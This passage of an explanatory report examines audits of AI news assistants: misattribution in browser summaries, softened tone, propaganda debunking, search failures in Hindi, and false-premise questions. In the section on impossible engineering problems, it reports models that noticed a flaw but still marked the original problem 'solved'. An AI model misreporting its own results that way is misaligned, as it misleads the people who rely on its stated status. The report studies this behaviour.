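In the hand-labelled sample, 163 sentences were not fully supported, and an annotator sorted them by cause. The largest group, with 51 sentences, credited a statement or action to the wrong person, often because the assistant merged what different people had said. In one article, a rights advocate said that about 200 immigration agents would begin sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials expected only that there would be sweeps in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's details to both advocates and officials.

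Another 37 sentences overstated what the article said or implied, and 27 used inaccurate wording. For example, one article said Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, but the summary said he had made none.

Some of the faults were harmless. In 19 sentences, the assistant had added correct background, such as the fact that the Sensex and Nifty stock indexes are Indian. Another 19 drew on text elsewhere on the web page, such as a video's title. One sentence counted as contradicted because it corrected the article, which had mistaken a chapter title for the title of Anthony Fauci's book. If all 39 count as correct, the share of acceptable sentences in the sample rises from 81% to 86%.

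Only nine sentences, about 1% of those in the sample, were inventions. One said that Trump had declined to name the cities for planned immigration raids because of security concerns, but the article gave no reason. Xia and colleagues stress how rare inventions are, but the nine sentences came from nine different summaries, so one summary in ten contained one. The sample had only 90 summaries, so the true share could be anywhere from about half that to nearly double.

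It is harder to agree with Xia and colleagues that most of the remaining faults are minor. In political reporting, a statement is often news because of who said it, and misattribution is one of the broadcasters' main complaints.

### Less slant and less anger

Xia and colleagues also compared the tone of the summaries with that of the articles. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, rated both for political slant, attitude to each party, anger and fear. About 31% of slanted articles received a less slanted summary, while about 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Anger changed most, with 56% of angry articles receiving a calmer summary and only 2% of articles without anger receiving an angry one.

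GPT-5.2's ratings of slant and anger matched a human annotator's only 80% of the time. But random mistakes would have produced changes in both directions, and on average each browser made about 4,600 articles calmer and only about 130 angrier.

This can count as an improvement. Xia and colleagues cite research that partisan news increases hostility between the parties, and that negative news lowers people's well-being and drives some away from the news altogether. The summaries were also clearer than the originals for 80% of unclear articles. A reader who wants the facts of a court ruling without the columnist's indignation may well prefer the summary.

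Removing an article's tone can count as a distortion, because tone carries information. A journalist who writes angrily about a policy tells readers that it matters and where the journalist stands. A calm summary of a one-sided article removes signs that might have helped readers recognize that the article was one-sided. Such a summary could misrepresent the article as a whole even if the article supported every sentence in it.

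Condensing a text can introduce fear that the original lacked. About 12% of articles without fear received a fearful summary, often because the summary kept the alarming statements and dropped the qualifications around them. One article opened with the news that a fire was under control, but its summaries began with the outbreak.

Xia and colleagues studied texts rather than readers, so it is still an open question whether softening is good for readers. They also found uneven softening in coverage of Republicans, which makes it harder to call the summaries neutral.

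| Articles that received a more neutral summary | Edge | Chrome | Comet | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Critical of Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% | 23% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Critical of Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans considerably more often than criticism of them. For Democrats, the two rates were about equal.

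Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles closely and suggest that the way journalists write is part of the cause. Praise tends to come through favourable framing and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism of Republicans was often the whole subject of an article, so a faithful summary had to keep it, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans.

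This can't explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarized the same articles. Comet reported an article's argument that blaming Trump for something was misleading, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased in this respect.

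The effect on the news as a whole is different because the sample had 4,203 articles critical of Republicans and only 835 favourable ones, so even a low rate of softening removed more criticism than praise. Each browser produced about 3,400 to 3,600 critical summaries and 470 to 717 favourable ones. Someone who read everything would therefore see slightly less hostility to Republicans in the summaries than in the articles, but someone who mainly reads outlets that support Republicans would mostly notice less praise.

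### Questions based on propaganda

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They chose these subjects to make good sources as hard to find as possible. They wrote two questions about each narrative. One was neutral and asked whether the event had happened. The other had a false premise, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the monastery, which is in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine.

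In mid-July, the testers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled".

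The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only the worst cases, which were chatbot answers that did not challenge the falsehood at all and first pages of search results where the only relevant links repeated it uncritically. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and the search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

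AI search summaries did worse than either. They debunked most of the falsehoods but left more of them unchallenged than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the claim. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the claim. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two.

The chatbots' advantage may come from how they use the pages they find. They don't seem to find better pages, since AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. But when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which a list of links can't do. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR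 that chatbots can also find corrections in other languages, including one that existed only in Turkish.

The ranking depends on how one counts muddled answers. About a quarter of the chatbots' answers were not debunks, so roughly 33 must have been muddled, besides the 12 complete failures. In one, Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. If muddled answers counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate would be about 25%, higher than the 15% for search. But a fair comparison would then also have to count search pages that mix true and false links as failures, and NPR's measure counts such a page as a success even if the reader clicks on the wrong link.

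The sample included only 15 narratives, all tested in English. Few Americans use Yandex, a Russian search engine, and including it may have made search look worse. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the rest. Chatbots therefore seem to succeed partly because they repeat journalists' work.

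### What the companies have said

AI companies have seldom responded directly to the broadcasters' figures. When the EBU published its audit in October 2025, Reuters' *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* quoted only earlier statements from them. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to solve hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output. Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had 93.9% factual accuracy, but these modes run long searches and differ from the ordinary answers the journalists assessed.

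DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the BBC's first audit by saying it helped users "discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". This statement didn't address the BBC's finding that many of those quotes were wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Report says companies ‘playing with fire’ as AI chatbots fail* (2025) reports that Apple went further, suspending its iPhone news summaries in January 2025 after they made serious mistakes and promising improvements in a later update.

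Google has made more specific objections to other tests. It told NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". When a test for *The New York Times* found about nine in ten AI Overviews accurate, a Google spokesperson complained to The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the testers had used one AI to grade another on an outdated benchmark full of errors. The objection to AI graders would also apply to Xia and colleagues' favourable result, although they checked their grader against human labels.

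Google is right that few people ask about obscure propaganda, so NPR's failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. This objection is weaker against the EBU, which based its questions on audiences' searches, and weaker still against the test before the US midterms, which took its questions from Google's own autocomplete. Useful links help only the readers who open them, and most readers don't do so regularly.

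Companies also correct errors testers show them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. This protects the next person who asks the same question, but it doesn't show how Bing would handle a new falsehood. Microsoft encourages users to check the sources, and the Miami Herald noted that the fine print under each AI Overview gives similar advice. Users who followed that advice every time would lose most of the products' convenience.

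### What people would otherwise read

Wack told NPR that people worried about AI and foreign influence should compare AI with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either. Caulfield made a similar point about the chatbots' results, saying that a teacher whose students used a search engine and got three-quarters of such questions right "would be ecstatic".

A failure rate can look better or worse depending on the comparison. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported for NewsGuard that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. That is poor for a news source, but the seven Chinese chatbots in the same test failed 53% of the time.

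Few of the studies behind either case compare assistants with the alternatives. NPR compared them with search engines, and it notes that earlier audits by Wack and by NewsGuard made no such comparison. Xia and colleagues measured slant and anger in both the summaries and the articles that readers would otherwise have read. But they judged the accuracy of the summaries against the articles, so the articles counted as accurate by definition. They did not include summaries written by people, which might also merge quotations and drop qualifications.

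The BBC and EBU audits didn't compare the assistants' answers with human-written news. The EBU could have mixed in answers written by reporters, or passages from published articles, and had the journalists mark them all without knowing which were which. Without such a test, nobody knows how much of the 45% reflects faults common in news writing generally. NPR also took part in the EBU's audit, so the different results don't simply reflect a dispute between broadcasters and their critics.

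The argument from comparison works best for outdated facts. Someone who searched for the death toll in Myanmar and opened an article from the first days after the earthquake would also have found a number that was too low. The argument works less well for errors that ordinary search results rarely produce, such as an invented BBC quotation or a suggestion that people who remember two stranded astronauts may be thinking of a film.

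How useful a summary is also depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. A summary with one doubtful sentence in six may well be an improvement for people who would have read only a headline, or nothing. People who would have read the whole article save time but lose some accuracy. Voters can look up a registration deadline on their election office's website, and a chatbot that is right nine times in ten is a poor substitute.

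## Would better search remove the errors?

An assistant can give a wrong answer because its search missed the right page or because the model mishandled the pages it received. Better search would prevent only the errors caused by missed pages. The most detailed evidence on how many errors each cause accounts for comes from the audit of six chatbots that Stanford HAI described, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbots about the day's news in six languages and sorted the wrong answers by cause. They then repeated part of the test with search switched off, and another part with a false statement in each question.

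### Six chatbots and the day's news

Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own journalists, so the articles are not translations of one English feed. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in all. The questions were about specific details, such as which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Each had five options, and the wrong ones resembled mistakes a careless reader might make, such as giving a number close to the correct one.

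All six models received the same questions on the same day with web search on, giving 12,600 answers. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the BBC article, even if the model had used other sources.

| Correct answers | All six services | Hindi | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
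| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| All models | 88.1% | 79.3% | 89.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in seven. GPT-4o-mini is an older, smaller model that the researchers included for reference. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so the researchers warn against reading much into its narrow lead over Grok 4.

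People who ask about the news don't get five options to choose from. On 6 April, the researchers gave the models one day's questions both with and without the options. Accuracy fell 16 to 17 points, from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o-mini about 22, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

The lower figure is probably closer to what users experience, but the 29% of written answers marked wrong may not all have contained a false statement. The graders, three language models including Gemini 3 Pro itself, also marked an answer wrong if it stated that the model could not find the information. The broadcasters would prefer such an answer to a confident guess.

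### What caused the wrong answers

The main test produced 1,497 wrong answers. Three language models sorted them into eight classes by majority vote.

| Class | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model answered from a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
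| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning or earlier beliefs to the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the correct source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model lost a qualifier, so that "proposed" became "enacted", for example |

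The two largest classes of error make up 71.5% of the total, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. When a model found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

Formatting errors are mostly a product of the test. In one case, GPT-5 correctly explained that India's Research and Analysis Wing, an intelligence service, belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but then selected the Ministry of External Affairs as its answer. Excluding these errors, retrieval would account for 79% of the total.

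These percentages are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and each chose a different class for 9.4%. Weaker models also made most of the errors, with about 43% from GPT-4o-mini and another 21% from GPT-5, so the percentages are less informative about the most accurate models. Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but no more than 9.7% of any other model's.

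### Faithful to a source and still wrong

Source divergence is the least familiar of these classes. On 9 February, the researchers asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. GPT-5 cited an Indian shipping website and chose 10%, another of the options. English-language maritime reports commonly give 10% to 12%. GPT-5's answer matched the page it cited, but that page disagreed with the article behind the question.

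Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" and describe the fault as a failure of "evidence binding", meaning that the model didn't tie its answer to the specific statement and source the question required. But the question didn't mention the BBC or any other source, so a user who asked it would have no reason to prefer 7% to 10%, and the study doesn't establish which figure is right. Some source divergence may therefore be disagreement between publications.

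Other examples have the same weakness. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season on Wikipedia, chose five million, and was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their literal scoring can penalize materially correct answers.

Some answers were wrong by any standard. When asked in Arabic how many people the authorities had evacuated from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 wrote that the number was about 50,000 but then selected 10,000. BBC Arabic had reported around 180,000. The pages GPT-5 cited had 50,000 in their headlines, perhaps because they were published earlier in the flood.

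### Why Hindi came last

Every model did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI puts the error rate, excluding GPT-4o-mini, at about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages. The models still wrote fluent Hindi. Their average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English, so they did not have a general problem with languages other than English.

Suzgun and colleagues mainly blame the search systems, which may index pages in the Devanagari script poorly or fail to match different spellings of Indian names. A model that can't find the Hindi article answers from an English page on the same subject. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to the Hindi questions.

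That finding is less striking than it sounds, because English Wikipedia received only 3.1% of the citations and Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, received 2.2%. In answers to the Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% and the most cited Russian outlet received 2.2%, yet the models got about 90% of those questions right. Citing English pages therefore can't by itself explain the Hindi result. It probably does more harm for local stories, whose details English pages lack. Many of the Hindi failures concerned village incidents, local administration or remarks by people the English-language press seldom covers.

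The choice of stories explains part of the gap. BBC Hindi published more about local events, transport and education, and the models did worse on these subjects in every language. Comparing questions on the same subject narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in Delhi might have received more Hindi pages.

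The researchers also could not establish why the models relied on English pages. Some events may have the most coverage in English. The models may favour English pages because of their training or write queries that lead to them, or the search services may rank those pages too highly. Separating these causes would require access to the companies' systems.

Other research supports the ranking explanation. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers, the programs that sort retrieved pages by relevance before a model reads them, systematically favoured English and the language of the question. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, varied the language of a question separately from the location it seemed to come from. Doing the same with news questions would show how much the American servers contributed to the Hindi gap.

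Products also differ in how many sources they cite in languages other than English. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined the citations in AI answers about mental health in seven languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English but 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Google's AI Overviews gave none in 30% of the Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so a company can evidently avoid most of this drop, although citing a consistent number of sources doesn't guarantee that they are good.

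Using more pages in the reader's own language would not always improve the answers. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false pro-China claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The test covered only ten claims, and three of the chatbots did worse in English. Still, better indexing of Mandarin sites could bring in more propaganda unless the assistant also judged sources better.

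### With search switched off

When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canada questions without web search, the assistants' accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 had the largest drop, going from about 1 error in 25 questions to about 12 in 25.

The models still got more than half of the questions right without any news from that day, while random guessing would have scored 20%. Their training had covered many of the people and continuing stories involved, and the answer options helped them guess.

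The strongest evidence that the Hindi gap is a search problem comes from testing GPT-5 with search switched off. Without search, it scored about 60% in Hindi and 58% in English. Search added only about 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English, so GPT-5's weakness in Hindi appeared only when it had to find pages. However, the Hindi and English questions were different and may not have been equally easy to guess.

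In ordinary use, an assistant may not search at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) gives an example from January. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied, "That didn't happen." On 5 January, two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent in deciding when to search.

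### Questions with a false premise

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a user's question. Gemini 3 Flash changed one fact in each of the US and Canada questions from four days. The researchers added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", and gave 100 of the altered questions to each of four models. The models scored between 19% and 70%, down from between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions.

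| Altered questions | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

One question followed the death of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson at 84. The altered version stated that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84, and asked for his birth name. The options included "Jesse Louis Jackson", "Jesse Louis Burns" and "None of the above". The son is alive, so the researchers counted "None of the above" as correct. GPT-5 wrote that the son's birth name is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., cited his Wikipedia page, and selected "Jesse Louis Jackson". It had probably given the son's name correctly, but a user would have been left believing that the son had died.

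A well-informed friend would have replied that it was the father who died, and that he was born Jesse Louis Burns. That name was one of the options, but a model that chose it would also have been marked wrong. The scores in the right-hand column therefore measure how often a model declined to choose any of the substantive answers, which isn't quite the same as how often it would have helped the user.

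Noticing a false premise and choosing the correct option are separate abilities, since a model can do either without the other. Another question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model might find the article, point out the wrong name in its reasoning, and still choose 53% because that is the only figure it found. This would explain how Claude noticed 78% of the false premises but chose correctly on only 46% of the questions. A model might also correctly choose "Insufficient information" because nothing it found matched any option, without noticing the mistake in the question. Grok 4's results fit that pattern, though Suzgun and colleagues credit its strong search with recovering the right facts.

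Whether the model points out the mistake may matter more to a user than which option it then selects, because someone who reads that the figure came from another organization already knows about the mistake.

The test was small and only in English, and the researchers call the results suggestive. The questions also differed from those that NPR and NewsGuard asked in July, such as the one about the monastery in Kyiv. Journalists publish corrections of propaganda, which an assistant can find. But the researchers had newly invented the mistake about Jesse Jackson's son, so nobody had published a correction, and a model could notice the mistake only by comparing the question with the news of the father's death.

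The phrasing of a question also matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites research in which models answering health questions agreed with false claims more often when the user presupposed them more strongly.

### Later models and impossible problems

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet have each had several successors since February. The best evidence on how newer models treat false premises comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". They were also given 25 valid problems to measure their ordinary ability.

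Models that solved more of the valid problems were not always better at rejecting the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 valid problems and rejected 28 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven. GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems.

Three other recent Claude models together failed to reject impossible problems 12 times. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". One problem included a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the data. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed this out, set the reading aside, and marked its answer as solved. A program that read only the status would have missed the flaw, even though an engineer could have found it in the full reply.

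In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected none of 20 impossible beam problems, and only five after the researchers spelled out the assumptions. The problems required no web search, so poor retrieval can't have caused these failures. However, beam problems are far removed from news, and progress on them is uneven.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a more general test by the company. Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These scores are not comparable with Suzgun and colleagues' because the questions differed.

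### How far better search would go

If perfect search had corrected every error caused by a retrieval failure or source divergence, the average error rate in the February test would have fallen from 11.9% to 3.4%. That is a best case, since a model can misread a good page, but it shows why Suzgun and colleagues expect more from better retrieval than from better models. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, supports their view. It compared 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims and found that they struggled to match professional fact-checkers' verdicts but did better with selected evidence.

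But the model does much of the searching. It writes the queries and chooses among the results, and Suzgun and colleagues concede that their classes don't cleanly separate these decisions from faults in the search system. In one of their examples of "retrieval and grounding failures", Claude was asked for the budget per episode of a Canadian television series. Its search found two sources that put the figure at less than five million Canadian dollars, which matched the BBC, but Claude chose C$3.6m because another source had mentioned "$3.6 million", apparently in US dollars.

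*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 200 puzzles that require searching in at least two languages. To solve one, a model must identify a town by connecting a church with a French name and a person with a Serbian one. Every model used the same Google search service, yet Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.7% of the puzzles on average and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 33.8%. The difference must therefore have come from how the models used the service.

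In 65.7% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify, the model had not searched in all the necessary languages. Only 5.8% came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. More often, the model tried a wrong language or stopped after some of the right ones. Just 1.9% of the errors came after the model had seen strong evidence for the answer. The puzzles are much harder than ordinary news questions, but these findings support both readings of the February results, that models seldom answer wrongly once they have good evidence and that they often fail to find it because they search badly.

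Better search would help least with false premises. In the Jackson example, GPT-5 found a suitable page about the man named in the question, and a better search engine would probably have returned the same page. GPT-5 would have had to check whether he had died, and nothing in the question suggested that he had. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as deferring to the user's facts, since the model searches for material that fits them. Models also differ widely on the same false-premise questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on the user's device made up answers to 69.1% of them, 42.7 percentage points more than Gemma, a small Google model.

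How much this matters depends on how often people's questions contain such mistakes, which these tests don't measure. If one question in twenty did, the February results imply that overall accuracy would fall by about 3.5 points for GPT-5 and 1.3 for Grok 4. Those losses are much smaller than the drops on the altered questions alone, but 1.3 points would still be a substantial addition to Grok 4's error rate of about 4%.

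Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises tend to do worse on normal questions, because weak fact-checking also rejects true premises. Perplexity made this mistake when it told *Wired* that reports of Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation. A model trained to question premises more often needs good search to tell a user's mistake from surprising news.

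Search can also introduce errors. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims at a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. During that year, AI companies gave the chatbots more web access and made them decline fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others. The results don't show how much of the rise came from search and how much from answering questions the chatbots had declined before.

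In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are sparse and questionable ones abound. Better indexing could therefore do only so much for village news in Hindi, because a search system can't find pages that nobody has written. Publishers also block AI crawlers from some pages that do exist.

Companies could remove some errors without a better index or a better model. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve their answers when he asks them to look at the evidence again. Companies could make chatbots do this automatically, and could have them search the web for every question about current events. But live searches use more computing power and make users wait longer, which is why, according to CJR, assistants don't run one every time.

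## Why published error rates differ

Gemini 3 Flash got about 4% of the BBC-based questions wrong in February 2026, while 45% of the answers in the broadcasters' audit had a significant issue. Both figures can be right because the testers counted different things. The table lists the testing choices behind these two results and three others. The last result in the table comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*.

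| Test | Unit | What counted as an error | Material | Judge | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Answer | Any significant issue, including poor links and missing context | Audiences' searches | Journalists | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Answer | Choosing the wrong option out of five | Details from the day's BBC articles | Answer key | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
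| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | Answer | Not giving the expected fact | The same kind, without options | Three language models | About 29% |
| Xia and colleagues, February–March 2026 | Sentence | Contradicting the article, or adding anything it doesn't support | Supplied articles | A language model | 2.5%, or 17.2% with unsupported additions |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Answer | A wrong answer to the question asked | Short factual questions | A language model | 9% |

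### Sentences and whole answers

An error rate per sentence is usually much lower than one per answer, because a single bad sentence makes the whole answer faulty. In the sample that Xia and colleagues checked by hand, browser summaries averaged about ten sentences. Suppose that 2.5% of sentences contradict the article, and that one error in a summary makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a ten-sentence summary contains no contradictions is then 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 0.78, so about 22% of such summaries would contain at least one.

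The article did not fully support 17.2% of sentences. By the same calculation, the chance that a summary has no such sentence is 0.828 to the tenth power, or about 0.15, so about 85% of summaries would have at least one.

Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers both figures. In 100 summaries of ten sentences each, a 2.5% contradiction rate means 25 contradictory sentences. If each affected summary contains two of them, only 12 or 13 summaries are affected, and if each contains five, only five are. Clustering is likely because some articles are harder to summarize than others. An article that quotes many people offers many chances to mix them up, and a misunderstanding in one sentence can carry over into the next. Xia and colleagues found that articles from Fox News and *The Guardian* received less accurate summaries in all three browsers, and articles from *Reason* more accurate ones.

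The actual share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence was 73.5%, not 85%. Most of the difference comes from Comet. If errors were independent, its average accuracy would leave 16% of ten-sentence summaries error-free, but the actual share was 42%. For Chrome, the same calculation gives 7%, and the actual share was 12%. Edge did slightly worse than predicted, with 25% of summaries error-free instead of 29%, perhaps because its summaries are longer than ten sentences.

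A per-answer error rate can also be converted into a per-sentence rate. In the broadcasters' audit, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy issue. If each answer had ten sentences and the errors were independent, errors in only 2.2% of sentences would produce that result. The browser study found a similar rate, with 2.5% of sentences contradicting the article, and presented it as good news.

The match between the two studies is partly luck, because the answers in the audit varied in length and the studies had different thresholds for counting a fault. The journalists in the audit counted only faults that could mislead a reader, while some of the contradictions counted in the browser study were as small as a plural in place of a singular. But much of the gap between the alarming and the reassuring headlines disappears when both error rates are expressed in the same unit.

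### Which faults count

The EBU's headline figure of 45% would rise to 81% if it included minor problems, and fall to 20% if it counted only significant accuracy issues.

Gemini's sourcing has a large effect on the 45% figure. Gemini gave a quarter of the answers but had 483 of the 848 significant sourcing issues, or 57%. The other three assistants had such issues in 18% of their answers. If Gemini had matched that rate, about 360 of its answers would not have had a significant sourcing issue, and the 45% could have fallen by as much as 13 points, to about 31%. The real fall would have been smaller, because some of those answers had other significant issues.

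Other tests don't measure some types of error. Multiple-choice scores don't reflect missing qualifications or useless links, and a model gets credit for choosing the right option even if its reason is bad. The browser study didn't count omissions, but the broadcasters' audit did assess context, and 14% of the answers had significant issues with it.

### Questions, judges and versions

The choice of questions can change a result as much as the choice of product. The EBU published error rates, excluding sourcing errors, for the six questions that caused the most problems and the six that caused the fewest. The rates averaged 44% for the hard questions, such as why the United States bombed Yemen and how Trump calculated his tariffs, and 15% for the easy ones, such as where Elon Musk is from and whether Türkiye is in the European Union. The assistants, journalists and criteria were the same for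 both sets, so an audit limited to the hard questions would have reported a much higher error rate than one limited to the easy questions.

The format matters too, since the error rate more than doubled when Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options.

Judges agree more often on some tasks than on others. The three language models that graded the written answers in that test only had to decide whether a short answer meant the same as a known one, and they were unanimous on 805 of 850. Deciding whether an article supports a sentence is harder. The two people who did this for Xia and colleagues agreed on 87% of sentences, but they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, because most sentences were supported. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.67 for the two people and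 0.915 for the three models.

Judges that agree closely can still be wrong, because language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In the browser study, though, the model's figures were close to those of human annotators, which is somewhat reassuring. The annotators found that 2.2% of the sentences in their sample contradicted the article and 16.4% were unverifiable, and the model's figures for the full set were 2.5% and 14.7%.

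The EBU did not publish a measure of how often two of its journalists would have given the same answer the same rating. Staff checks of issues marked as significant would have removed false alarms, but would not have found serious faults that a journalist had missed or marked as minor.

Results also go out of date quickly. The EBU tested the free version of ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5 by the time the audit appeared in October 2025. A result for "AI assistants" depends heavily on which ones the testers included. In the February 2026 test, models available at the same time had error rates between 4% and 31% on the same questions.

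### The test for *The New York Times*

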